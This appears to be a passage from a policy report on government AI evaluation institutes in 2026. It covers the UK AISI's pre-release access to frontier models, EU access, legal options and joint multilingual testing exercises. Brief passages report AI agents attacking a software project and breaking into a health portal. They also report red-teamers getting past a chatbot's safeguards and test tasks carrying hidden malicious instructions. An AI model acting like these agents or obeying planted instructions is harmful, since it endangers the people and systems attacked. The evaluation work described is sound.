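Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, explained the loss of access in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. He pointed out that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic had not singled out AISI. He also mentioned the test of GPT-6 Astra and, according to Mint, said that AISI's relationships let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". His explanation was accurate but not very reassuring, because AISI can't know whether a model represents a jump until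 someone has tested it, and on this occasion Anthropic and possibly the White House had made that judgement for it.

Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained on 7 September that his committee had asked to meet AISI in July, had received no reply until that week, and had then been offered a date in a parliamentary recess. Parliament had some trouble finding out what was happening at AISI, which depends on companies for access and has no law setting out what access they must give it.

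On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) notes that representatives of Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond to questions. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed the next day that AISI would be able to test the latest models before release. He had lobbied for the change, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. When a reporter asked him how long the agreement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports.

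AISI did later get early access to a Mythos model, after missing the previous one. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which AISI published on 2 December, draws on pre-release tests, including one of a version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November. AISI's Zero Energy results on GPT-6.2 Astra also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. These results don't show how much time AISI had, or whether American reviewers still went first.

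### Washington's reasons and Britain's

The White House wanted to secure American systems before foreign partners received the models. A sensible argument for this is that a model good at finding software flaws gives its first users a head start, and flaws take much longer to repair than to find. Britain has the same difficulty. Two government pilots there used frontier AI to identify more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, and officials are still working on ways to fix them faster. Each additional tester also adds another place where something can go wrong. American officials could fairly cite AISI's tests in July as an example, although OpenAI and Anthropic had containment failures in the same period.

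This argument is a better reason for a short delay than for excluding AISI. A tester with black-box access never holds the model's parameters, and Britain is among America's closest intelligence partners. Excluding AISI also hurts Americans. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite government accounts crediting AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and fixing those flaws protects American users too.

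Britain responded to the request by saying that the risks "do not stop at national borders". A breach in Australia supported this. Reuters reports that on 23 September, the day before Politico's story, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June. Once a company puts a model on general sale, a criminal can use it against a hospital in Leeds as easily as against one in Chicago, so the British government needs a warning as much as the American one does.

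British evaluators would not necessarily have to run the test themselves. The United States could test the model and pass the results to London, which would warn Britain without giving it the model. But Britain would have to trust results it could not check, and the American system has become less open. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among the officials who halted CAISI's publications in June. Analysts cited in the article doubted that the centre would keep sharing findings with the public and researchers if security agencies took more control. Governments might still share findings privately, but nobody outside could judge their quality.

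If the US government asks to test a model first but sets no deadline for its review, the request can have the same effect as a ban on AISI testing the model before release. Suppose a developer has a model ready three weeks before launch. A one-week American review leaves AISI two weeks, which is enough for some serious work, but a three-week review leaves it no time before launch.

In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from the Office of Senator Gillibrand, some American senators observe that many questions about carrying out the June order remain open, and ask the administration to work with Congress on a public and durable framework for evaluating frontier models. They are concerned about American companies and their customers, but clearer rules would also benefit allied governments. If a law set a time limit for American reviews, AISI could at least plan around it. According to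 Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), the administration had declined to make its framework public, despite a request from organisations on both the left and the right.

### Other allies got less, and later

The EU's record shows how unusual Britain's position is. By May 2026 the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos but could not yet say whether it would get access. OpenAI had offered the Commission GPT-5.5 Cyber without being asked, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports. Late that month Anthropic proposed giving access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Negotiations over the type and scope of access then took months, and the American restrictions complicated them. ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU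 access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that the agency was also testing GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | When it appeared | Britain's AISI | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Published results six days after the announcement | Still negotiating in May |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Tested it before release | ENISA was testing it by 10 September |
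| GPT-6 Astra | About the start of September 2026 | Tested it before release | ENISA was testing it by 11 September |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | No access before release | No access |

By the time ENISA received Mythos 5, Anthropic had already replaced it with a version that ENISA could not have. The agency can still usefully look for flaws in European systems with Mythos 5, but it got access much too late to influence how Anthropic releases the model.

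No other ally seems to have had better access to the Mythos models. The governments of Japan, Canada and Australia could test neither Mythos Preview in April nor Mythos 5.1 in September. They may have tested other models, since governments don't always disclose this. AISI's work on Mythos made other countries want to learn from the institute. In April Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, announced plans to work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Britain can teach these countries its methods, but it presumably can't share models that developers have agreed to show only to AISI.

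### What a legal power would change

The obvious remedy is to make access compulsory, as the EU has done for models on its market. From 2 August, the AI Office could enforce its right to evaluate them. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 about five weeks later, but there is little evidence beyond the timing that the law helped. Anthropic had proposed access in May, the Commission's spokesman credited "constructive engagement", and there is no sign that the AI Office issued an order.

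Compulsory access has a serious gap because the most dangerous models may never reach the market that the law covers. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States. The EU's rules apply to companies that place models on the EU market, so the AI Office would have had difficulty demanding access to Mythos 5.1. A British law with the same structure would not have helped AISI in early September.

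Parliament could pass a broader law covering any developer with an office or customers in Britain. Such a law would reach the big American companies and would be strongest against Google DeepMind, because its headquarters are in London. But if American law forbids a company to share a model with foreigners and British law requires it to, the company has to break one of the two. An American company will usually obey the US government, because that government can shut it down.

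A legal duty would have been more useful against the September request, which was not binding. OpenAI and Anthropic could have replied that British law required them to give AISI access, and the White House would have had to decide whether the matter was worth a formal order. Without such a law, the companies had a strong reason to comply, because Washington had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three months earlier. The risk for Britain is that Washington might have issued the order. A formal ban might have lasted longer than the request's 17 days, because reversing a ban is more embarrassing than dropping a request that the White House never publicly announced.

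A legal power could also make AISI's access worse. AISI benefits from talking to the company staff who know a model best, and a law can make a company hand over a model much more easily than it can make its engineers helpful. A modest law might avoid most of this problem by setting a minimum, such as two weeks of testing with safeguards off before any British release, and leaving any further access to agreement.

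*How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) argues for combining British expertise with European enforcement, because each has what the other lacks. This is a good idea for models on sale in Europe, but it wouldn't have secured access to Mythos 5.1, which neither of them could get.

For now, Britain still asks developers to cooperate with testing. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for international agreement that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, but it mentions no power to compel them. He hopes to get a "Manchester Compact" on AI signed at a G20 summit in November 2027. Trump, whose agreement would matter most, wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is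 a strong and smart president, as the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports.

### Conditions on sale and testing after release

A government could instead let companies decide whether to submit a model for testing, but bar them from selling any model its evaluators haven't tested. This is easier to enforce than a demand for access, since a company that refuses loses its sales in that country. It works best for a large market like the EU. A small country that tried it would probably go without the model, while criminals used it from abroad against that country's banks. Its defenders would then be in the position the 42 signatories complained about in June.

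A narrower condition would have fewer drawbacks. A government could require testing only for models that its own departments or critical infrastructure use. Britain's health, education and security services increasingly depend on American companies, which gives Britain some bargaining power as a customer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that domestic firms will need to evaluate models for some uses in critical infrastructure, and that AISI could help set the requirements. Such a rule would protect public services from bad purchases, but the government would not learn from it what an attacker could do with a model that no department had bought.

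A government doesn't need anyone's permission to test a model once it is on general sale. It can open an account and start the same day, but the model's safeguards will be on, which is a large handicap. Fable 5, for instance, is essentially Mythos 5 with guardrails, so a customer who tested its ability to carry out cyber attacks might measure little except how often it refused. A skilled team can get past the safeguards. AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. But a developer may close the accounts of people who try.

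The delay matters little for some purposes. If a government mainly wants to tell companies to patch faster, results a week after release are nearly as good as results a week before. They are much less useful if it wants the developer to fix a flaw before criminals find it. Waiting for release does not help at all with a model like Mythos 5.1, which a British tester could not buy.

Some people would rather avoid the problem by building a British model. Lord Tarassenko, who advises the Alan Turing Institute, told the Lords that the institute could lead a team to train one for millions of pounds, not billions. A model that cheap would almost certainly be well behind the frontier. Building it would train people who could become evaluators, but Britain would still need to test American models, because those are the ones its companies and many of its attackers will use. The government prefers to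 invest in parts of the AI supply chain that other countries need, and is putting £1.1 billion into AI hardware. This might eventually give Britain something to bargain with, but its best bargaining asset at present is probably AISI, because it gives developers free, expert testing.

### What any country can test

Open-weight models are the exception, since neither the developer nor its government can stop anyone from testing them. A new institute in Nairobi could retrain a Chinese open-weight model or examine its internal activity, while AISI has to negotiate with an American company for that kind of access. The institute could also publish whatever it found.

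These models are also worth testing in their own right, because a criminal who runs one on private hardware has no company watching for misuse and can remove the safeguards just as an evaluator can. But the test comes after release. If evaluators find a dangerous ability, they can warn defenders, but the developer can't remove it from the copies that thousands of people have already downloaded.

The main limit of testing only open-weight models is that they lag behind closed ones, by four to seven months in AISI's cyber tests. If frontier capabilities double every four months, as ministers told British businesses in April, that lag puts closed models ahead by a factor of 2 to about 3.4. When an open-weight model can complete cyber tasks that take a human 5 hours, closed models could complete tasks that take 10 to 17 hours. The figures are rough, but a country that tested only open-weight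 models would underestimate the most capable attackers.

Other governments could still use the results AISI publishes on a closed model to predict roughly what anyone will be able to download half a year later. They can check the prediction themselves when the open-weight version arrives. This might be the best use of time for a government with a small team.

The forecast works for capability but not for behaviour. After Mythos 5 attacked the real software project in July, Anthropic replayed the episode many times from a particular point in the record. According to Kumari, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models in similar conditions. If models differ that much in the same situation, an evaluator can't learn how a closed model will behave by studying an open-weight model of similar ability, and so needs the developer's consent to test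 the closed model itself.

The supply of strong open-weight models may not last either. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* says that Chinese companies tend, "for now", to release their models' parameters. They could stop for commercial reasons, or because the Chinese government decided, as the US government did in June, that its country's best models were too useful to share. A government would keep any model it had already downloaded, but at the current pace, that model would be a poor guide to the capabilities of the best models within a year.

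## Does joint testing give more countries the ability to evaluate?

Joint testing has given several governments practice at running evaluations, but it has not given them access to new models, which Britain had to fight for in 2026. The international network of government institutes has published three joint exercises, in which three, four and then six institutes ran models. As far as the published reports show, every model tested had already been released. There is no record of Kenya's institute, the only African member, running a model in any exercise.

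### The network and its shared tools

Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops the word "safety", and the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the science of evaluation as the members' new focus. The United States still takes part, and its standards agency, NIST, announced the members' agreed practices in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation,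 and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

Neither China nor India is a member of the network, but it has tested models in Mandarin, Hindi and Telugu with annotators from the institutes of Australia, Singapore and Canada. These annotators know the languages, but working with them doesn't let the network compare methods with evaluators in Shanghai or Delhi. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) proposes linking the network to the UN's scientific panel on AI, which all 193 UN members created. That might eventually give China and India some influence over what the network measures.

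Members share two free software frameworks, AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. Both send test questions to a model, handle errors and record the results. Institutes that use the same framework can compare their results more easily. Countries outside the network can also download both frameworks.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the first best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, came out in July 2026 around a meeting in Seoul. Its advice on elicitation is specific enough to follow. A team should explore with two to five questions, tune its prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the test, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% unseen until the final measurement. It should compare early scores with published ones, because a hosting company may be serving a weakened copy of the model. If a language model grades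 the answers, people should grade a sample too.

The document covers only automatically graded tests that somebody else has already built, which excludes most of the difficult work. It doesn't explain how to build a test, interpret the result, attack a model's safeguards or run studies on people, and it refers readers elsewhere for most questions about agents. A new institute could use it to run a knowledge test properly, but would get little help with anything like Zero Energy. The members also left open which steps a team should prioritise when it can't do them all, which is probably what a small institute most needs to know.

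France's institute published a separate paper on that question. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the French paper recommends working out which decision a test will inform and starting with light tests. The members plan to write more guidance, particularly on agents.

### The three joint exercises

In the pilot exercise of November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that some of the tests were probably too easy for the model, but the aim was to compare methods. On school mathematics problems, the model scored 96.4% in the American team's test, 94.8% in the British team's and 89.9% in the Singaporean team's. The teams then shared their code and records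 and found that their software differed in how it picked out the model's answer and how much it let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

Three government teams gave the same model the same reading test, which included unanswerable questions, and got scores up to 9.4 points apart. The model scored 82.7 in the American team's run, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. The American team had spent more time on its prompts and had asked the model to reason step by step. The American team ran the third test, which covered 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples in the prompts were all in English.

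The second exercise, published in February 2025, tested whether safeguards hold across languages. Singapore and Japan led this part. Members produced more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Singapore ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, and each institute's annotators judged the answers in languages they knew.

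In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), annotators found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, and safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks. Local knowledge sometimes changed what counted as a good answer. For example, Canada's annotators pointed out that one prompt about copyright violation concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

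Britain led a separate cyber strand. It ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, and on an internal test from France, while Japan and South Korea supplied translations. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) reports that agreeing on prompts beforehand saved time compared with the pilot.

The third exercise, whose results were published in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools in each language. Members translated them from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks were openly criminal requests. Others were innocent requests that led the agent to a file containing a hidden malicious instruction, or that a careless agent could carry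 out in a harmful way.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for a large closed model and 23% for a smaller open-weight one. These rates reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent also failed the test if it couldn't complete an innocent task for technical reasons. Such failures affected about 30% of the innocent tasks in English. In Farsi, the agents often started a harmful task but could not finish it. The Canadian team that analysed the Farsi results expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

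Britain led the cyber part of the joint testing, working with Australia and the EU AI Office. They tested two open-weight models on 119 tasks under different settings. Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, unlike in AISI's later tests of newer models. The teams found signs of test-environment faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. For example, one task referred to a file that did not exist.

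### Control over the test and over its resources

A government that takes part in a joint test may still be unable to repeat it alone. Adan and colleagues explain this by separating two kinds of authority. Design authority means deciding what to test and how. Full design authority covers the rules of the evaluation, such as what counts as harm and how to score an answer, while a more limited form is contributing tasks or languages under someone else's rules. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs.

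An evaluator can have both kinds of authority, only the first, only the second, or neither. The table shows how many of the 12 African evaluation projects in the study fall into each group.

| Configuration | Who designs the evaluation | Who controls its resources | African projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Mainly others | Others | 4 |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or the project has none | 5 |
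| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least partly | 3 |
| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator runs the tests | 0 |

The 12 projects date from 2022 to 2025. Three researchers classified each one separately from public documents and then settled their disagreements by discussion.

A Spanish study of fetal ultrasound scans is an example of extractive collaboration. Hospitals in five African countries supplied the images, and ten co-authors from African institutions got credit for collecting them, but researchers in Spain designed the study and did the analysis. The study ran on one ordinary graphics card, so a lack of computing power does not explain why the African hospitals had no part in the analysis.

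Some researchers can design evaluations but depend on others for the resources to run them. Masakhane, an African research community, designed AfroBench, a benchmark of 64 African languages, but ran it on credits from Google and OpenAI. IrokoBench, another Masakhane benchmark, needed five separate short-term sources of support. A Kenyan critique of OpenAI's HealthBench proposed but did not run an alternative based on clinical guidelines.

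Only two projects reached what Adan and colleagues call high independence. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, studied speech recognition with about 20 hours of computing on high-end chips, paid for by an American foundation. South African universities built SAfriSenti, a collection of more than 115,000 tweets in five languages, with no dedicated funding. They used their own hardware and paid cloud services, and the size of the collection depended on how many volunteers would label tweets. These projects show that an evaluator can control useful work on a small budget, though neither tested a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

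All 12 projects ran on temporary resources, such as grants, credits or a place in a joint exercise. None had all three of dedicated computing, a permanent team and a multi-year mandate. Kenya's institute has the team and the mandate but, according to the public record, no dedicated computing.

### Kenya and Canada

African evaluators might lack control simply because their institutions have less money. To check this, Adan and colleagues recorded the role of every network member, including the rich ones, in the three exercises. This gave 29 records, because the United States did not take part in the third exercise. The pilot's report names only its three leaders, so seven of the records are blank, which leaves 22 known roles. The table counts only the exercises in which an institute has a recorded role.

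| Institute | Led the exercise | Led it or designed part of it | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Singapore | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Japan | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| United States | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Australia | None | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| France | None | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| South Korea | None | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| EU AI Office | None | None | 1 of 2 |
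| Kenya | None | 1 of 2 | None |
| Canada | None | None | None |

The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models tested in it. In July 2025, the EU AI Office ran cyber tests that others had designed.

Kenya's part in designing the tests grew. The pilot covered Swahili, but there is no documented African role in it. In the second exercise, Kenyan staff annotated the Swahili answers and wrote the analysis. They found differences of up to 31 percentage points between the two models, and cases where a model gave a warning but still provided some of the harmful instructions.

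For the third exercise, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and the tools to go with them. Its staff also translated the full set of tasks into Kiswahili, annotated the results and helped analyse the cyber tests. France was the only other non-leading member to contribute new tasks. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them under its own framework. Of the four non-leading institutes that contributed substantially to the design, only Kenya has no record of running models.

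Canada is much richer, but its recorded role was similar. It translated, annotated and analysed, and Adan and colleagues found no record of it running models. They conclude that national income cannot fully explain who runs the tests, and that how the network divides the work also matters.

However, their record for Canada seems incomplete. In the Farsi section of the third report, which Canada's institute wrote, Seah and colleagues describe an additional test with Granite Guardian, a small model that screens prompts for harm. It flagged all the fraud prompts and 96.5% of the others. The test was minor, but the Canadian team presumably ran it. Canada has also influenced the network in ways that the 29 records don't cover. Its institute wrote ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, one of four good-practice papers by members. The EU AI Office, France and Singapore wrote the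 others. Kenya's position is therefore weaker than Canada's, and comparing the two is less useful than it first appears.

### Where automated scoring was least reliable

In the July 2025 exercise, two language models graded the agents' behaviour and people checked the grades. One grader disagreed with the human annotators in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most categories, and the graders were usually too lenient. One of Kenya's tasks told the agent to pose as a sales agent and give a customer a payment code. Both agents did so in English and in Telugu, but one grader marked this as a failure in English and a pass in Telugu.

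Adan and colleagues argue that the leaders' instruments worked worst in the languages of the participants who had the least control over those instruments. They accept that the records can't show that the lack of control caused the poor results. The pattern itself is also fairly weak, because although Kenya was responsible for Kiswahili and Canada for Telugu, Singapore, which led the exercise, handled Hindi itself.

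The February 2025 results fit even less well. The grader disagreed with people most often in Japanese (18.9%), the language of one of the two leaders. Kiswahili was not among the six languages where disagreement exceeded 5%. The amount of training data in each language may explain more than the network's politics does, but it can't easily explain the Japanese result.

The July ranking depends on how the institutes counted. Australia's team reported disagreement rates for Mandarin of 34% to 65%, depending on the grader and the type of risk, compared with about 30% to 45% for Kiswahili. The Mandarin figures seem to include cases that people had marked as impossible to judge, but the main comparison excludes those cases.

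The annotators may also have applied different standards. Thirteen of the fraud tasks hid a malicious instruction inside an innocent job. Annotators passed the larger agent on all 13 in Kiswahili, but on 4 in English, 3 in Japanese and 1 in Mandarin. The agent may have ignored hidden instructions that it understood poorly in Kiswahili, or the Kenyan annotators may have been more generous. Nobody can tell which unless people from two institutes judge the same answers. Without that check, a difference between annotators also can't be distinguished from an error by the automated grader.

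### What the records cannot show

An institute with no record of running models may still have been able to run them. Japan has no record of running tests in the third exercise, but it surely still knew how, since it had run its own in the second. It may have agreed to leave that work to Singapore. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that Canada and Kenya may have made similar agreements. The official accounts also differ on who led the July exercise. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists Japan as a leader, while Seah and colleagues name only Singapore and Britain.

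The main finding from the African projects is that those with authority over design but not infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues concede that this link is partly built into their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. But the definitions affect the result more than they concede. They rate a project as partially independent if it controls design and publication but depends on resources that others can withdraw, and as highly independent only if it also controls execution. So a project that lacked control of its resources could not have got the top rating, whatever its evaluators managed to do.

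The rating of resources is also debatable. Sunbird's foundation grant counts as the evaluator's own resource because the funder can't withdraw it at will during the funded period. Lelapa AI, a South African company, is rated as having only partial control of its resources because it relies on free credits from Microsoft. That distinction is reasonable for judging a single project, but the work ends if the grant isn't renewed, as it does when credits expire.

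With only 12 projects, making a few choices differently could change the findings. Two of the 12 ran no models. Another, an American study of African herbal medicine, drew on published literature and had no authors at African institutions, so it offers little evidence about how collaboration works. Two more are Kenya's roles in the joint exercises, so the evidence from the African projects and the network records partly overlaps.

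The framework is still useful for describing an arrangement because it prompts officials to ask who will run the test next year, which a list of participating countries does not show. The evidence shows that Kenya contributed more to the tests themselves than to running them. It does not show that joint testing kept Kenya dependent, because nobody knows what Kenya's institute could have done without joint testing.

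### What participants gained and what would make it last

Several institutes took on more of the technical work. There is no record of France, South Korea or the EU AI Office running models in February 2025, but all three ran some in July. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) lists the office as one of three members that ran the cyber tests on agents. France tried a different model and a simpler prompt for the automated grader. South Korea tested whether an agent's temperature setting affected its safety and found no significant difference. The exercises may not explain all of this change, since the institutes may have been hiring and building their systems anyway, but they at least gave the teams a reason to run tests and colleagues to compare results with.

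Kenya gained influence over the content of the tests. One of its tasks asked an agent to impersonate the telephone company Safaricom and send a customer to a fake page for resetting a mobile-money PIN. Both agents refused in English but complied in Telugu. For the Hindi version, Singapore's team replaced Safaricom with the Indian company Airtel. The task drew on a risk familiar in Kenya and exposed a weakness that matters to Telugu speakers in India, which testers in Singapore or London could easily have missed.

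Before the network's first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) recommended topics on which members could achieve more together than separately. Testing in many languages is a good example, since few institutes could find native speakers of all ten languages among their own staff.

Kenya could also repeat much of this work now without Singapore's permission, because the prompts from the second exercise are public, Moonshot is free, and both models are open-weight. It would still need computing power and engineers. The agent tests would be harder to repeat exactly, because one of the two agents was a closed model, which its developer can change or retire.

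To turn participation into lasting capacity, Adan and colleagues want joint exercises to meet five conditions:

- Each participant leads work on at least one type of harm, including how to score it.
- Each participant gets models and computing directly, not only through the leader's platform.
- Written terms guarantee access for several years.
- Tasks reflect the risks in participants' own countries, and someone checks automated graders in every language.
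- Participants may publish separately and keep using the data and tools they helped to build.

Kenya's role in July 2025 partly met the first and last two of these, since Kenya contributed tasks about local risks and its staff were credited as co-authors. The role did not meet the second, and the public record doesn't show whether it met the third.

The network has a sensible reason to let one institute run most of the tests, since a common set-up makes results easier to compare and saves time, as the members found in February 2025. But the members also lose a check on their results. In the pilot, Singapore discovered the mistake in its mathematics score because two other institutes had run the same test. If Singapore had run it for everyone, the model's score might have stayed at 89.9%, and its team would not have learned why that was wrong.

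Labour would be better divided if the leader ran the full set and each participant reran part of it. Kenya, for example, could run its own ten tasks in Kiswahili and English and explain any difference from Singapore's results. Ten tasks need little computing, and running them would give the Kenyan team practice at finding faults in its set-up, which annotation does not provide. The team would also need funding that continues after the exercise. Adan and colleagues ask governments and international bodies to fund institutions for several years at a time, with their own computing, because a team that breaks up after each project has to learn the work again.

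Joint testing can't solve the problem of access to closed models. Australia ran models in two of the network's exercises and still could not test Claude Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.1.

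## Which evaluation knowledge can governments share, and which do they keep?

Governments can share testing software, standards and definitions with little risk. They mostly withhold unreleased models, pre-release test results and intelligence about rivals, or share them only with a few close allies. Detailed test methods are the hardest to decide on, because a new institute needs them to run good tests but an attacker could use some of them to misuse a model.

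### What a government gains and risks by sharing

Sharing spreads scarce skills and saves other institutes from repeating work. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what Britain and the United States should share, as the members of the international network with the most to give. Neither has enough evaluators, so both gain if other countries learn to do some of the work. When institutes agree on standards, companies no longer have to satisfy conflicting expectations and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. Other governments are also more likely to believe a warning from an institute that is usually open with them.

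The main risk is a leak. Criminals could use a leaked method to get dangerous help from a model, and a rival state could use a company's secrets to catch up. Even a result alone can help a rival by showing which line of research is promising. Companies might also stop cooperating with an institute that shared their secrets, which would be serious for AISI and CAISI because neither can force companies to cooperate.

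A document is more likely to leak when more governments receive it. Suppose each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. If the United States shares it with one ally, the risk is 2%. If it shares it with all nine other members of the network, the risk is 1 − 0.98<sup>9</sup>, or about 17%. The added risk doesn't matter for free software, which does no harm if it leaks, but it is a good reason to share a dangerous method with only one or two allies.

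Thurnherr also mentions drawbacks that the framework leaves out. Preparing information for others takes staff time, a plan is harder to change once several governments have adopted it, and institutes that use the same methods may all make the same mistake.

### Thurnherr's three tiers

Thurnherr's framework takes information that would be useful to share and asks two questions about it:

- Does it include sensitive or proprietary information?
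- If it leaked, could it advance AI capabilities or harm national security?

If the answer to both questions is no, AISI and CAISI should share the information with the whole network by default. If either answer is yes, they should keep it from the network for now, though they might share it with a particular ally. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, they should decide case by case.

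| Tier | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Share by default ("no brainers") | Strategy and lessons about running an institute; evaluation standards; risk management standards; evaluation software; definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case ("gray area") | Preliminary research; risk estimates and capability forecasts; detailed evaluation methods; pre-release test results once the model is out; results of tests done after release |
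| Keep from the network ("high trust") | Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies; pre-release test results while the model is still unreleased; pre-release access; proprietary information such as parameters, datasets and algorithms |

Pre-release test results move from the bottom tier to the middle one on the day the model launches. This protects the developer's commercial secrets, but most members of the network learn about a dangerous model no earlier than criminals do.

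The categories are broad. For example, "evaluation results" covers results on a model's ability to do school mathematics and on its ability to attack a power station, which no security service would treat alike. Thurnherr acknowledges this and wants future work to divide the categories more finely.

### Which assumptions 2026 has changed

Thurnherr did the research in 2024 and warned that the framework would need frequent revision. It could become outdated if, for example, AISI and CAISI lost their information advantage, the network changed, or either institute gained the power to compel companies.

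The biggest change is that Britain and the United States are no longer in the same position. Thurnherr treats both as holding information and deciding what to share with everyone else. After the White House asked developers in September to withhold new models from AISI, Britain was also waiting to see what it would receive. American officials could now apply Thurnherr's two questions to Britain.

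Within the United States, the most sensitive information seems to have moved from CAISI to the security agencies. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites an Axios report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, oversees unreleased models through something like "a secret regulatory regime". CAISI can't share information with other institutes in the international network if the NSA hasn't told CAISI about it.

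Thurnherr expected companies' goodwill to matter less if the British or American institute gained legal powers. Neither has, but since August the EU AI Office, another member of the network, has been able to fine developers. A company that confidentially shows AISI a weakness may now worry that the finding will reach the office. Sharing detailed results with the whole network is therefore probably riskier for AISI's relationships with companies than it was in 2024.

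Incidents have been harder to keep secret than the framework suggests. Thurnherr put detailed reports of break-ins at AI companies in the most sensitive tier because they could help a thief steal a model. But in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their own agents. An institute gains little by withholding such a report from its allies if the company has already described the incident on its blog.

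Experience has supported the case for sharing the lowest-risk items. Members of the network still use one another's software, and in July they published joint advice on running automated tests.

### One cyber test, part by part

A government can share some parts of an evaluation and withhold others. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, partly on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The table sorts the parts of such a test by Thurnherr's tiers and compares them with what governments and companies have done.

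| Part of the test | Thurnherr's tier | Practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Share by default | AISI gives away its framework, Inspect, and CAISI uses it |
| Standards | Share by default | The Kimi K3 report gives the number of attempts, the token limit and the scoring |
| Task set | Case by case, as part of detailed methods | Both institutes used The Last Ones, while everyone else got a description of it |
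| Elicitation method | Case by case | The network published general advice, and AISI keeps much of its other research private |
| Results before release | Keep | AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview only after Anthropic had announced the model |
| Results after release | Case by case | AISI and CAISI published results a week after Kimi K3's release |
| Model access | Keep | Developers choose who tests a closed model, but anyone can download an open-weight one |

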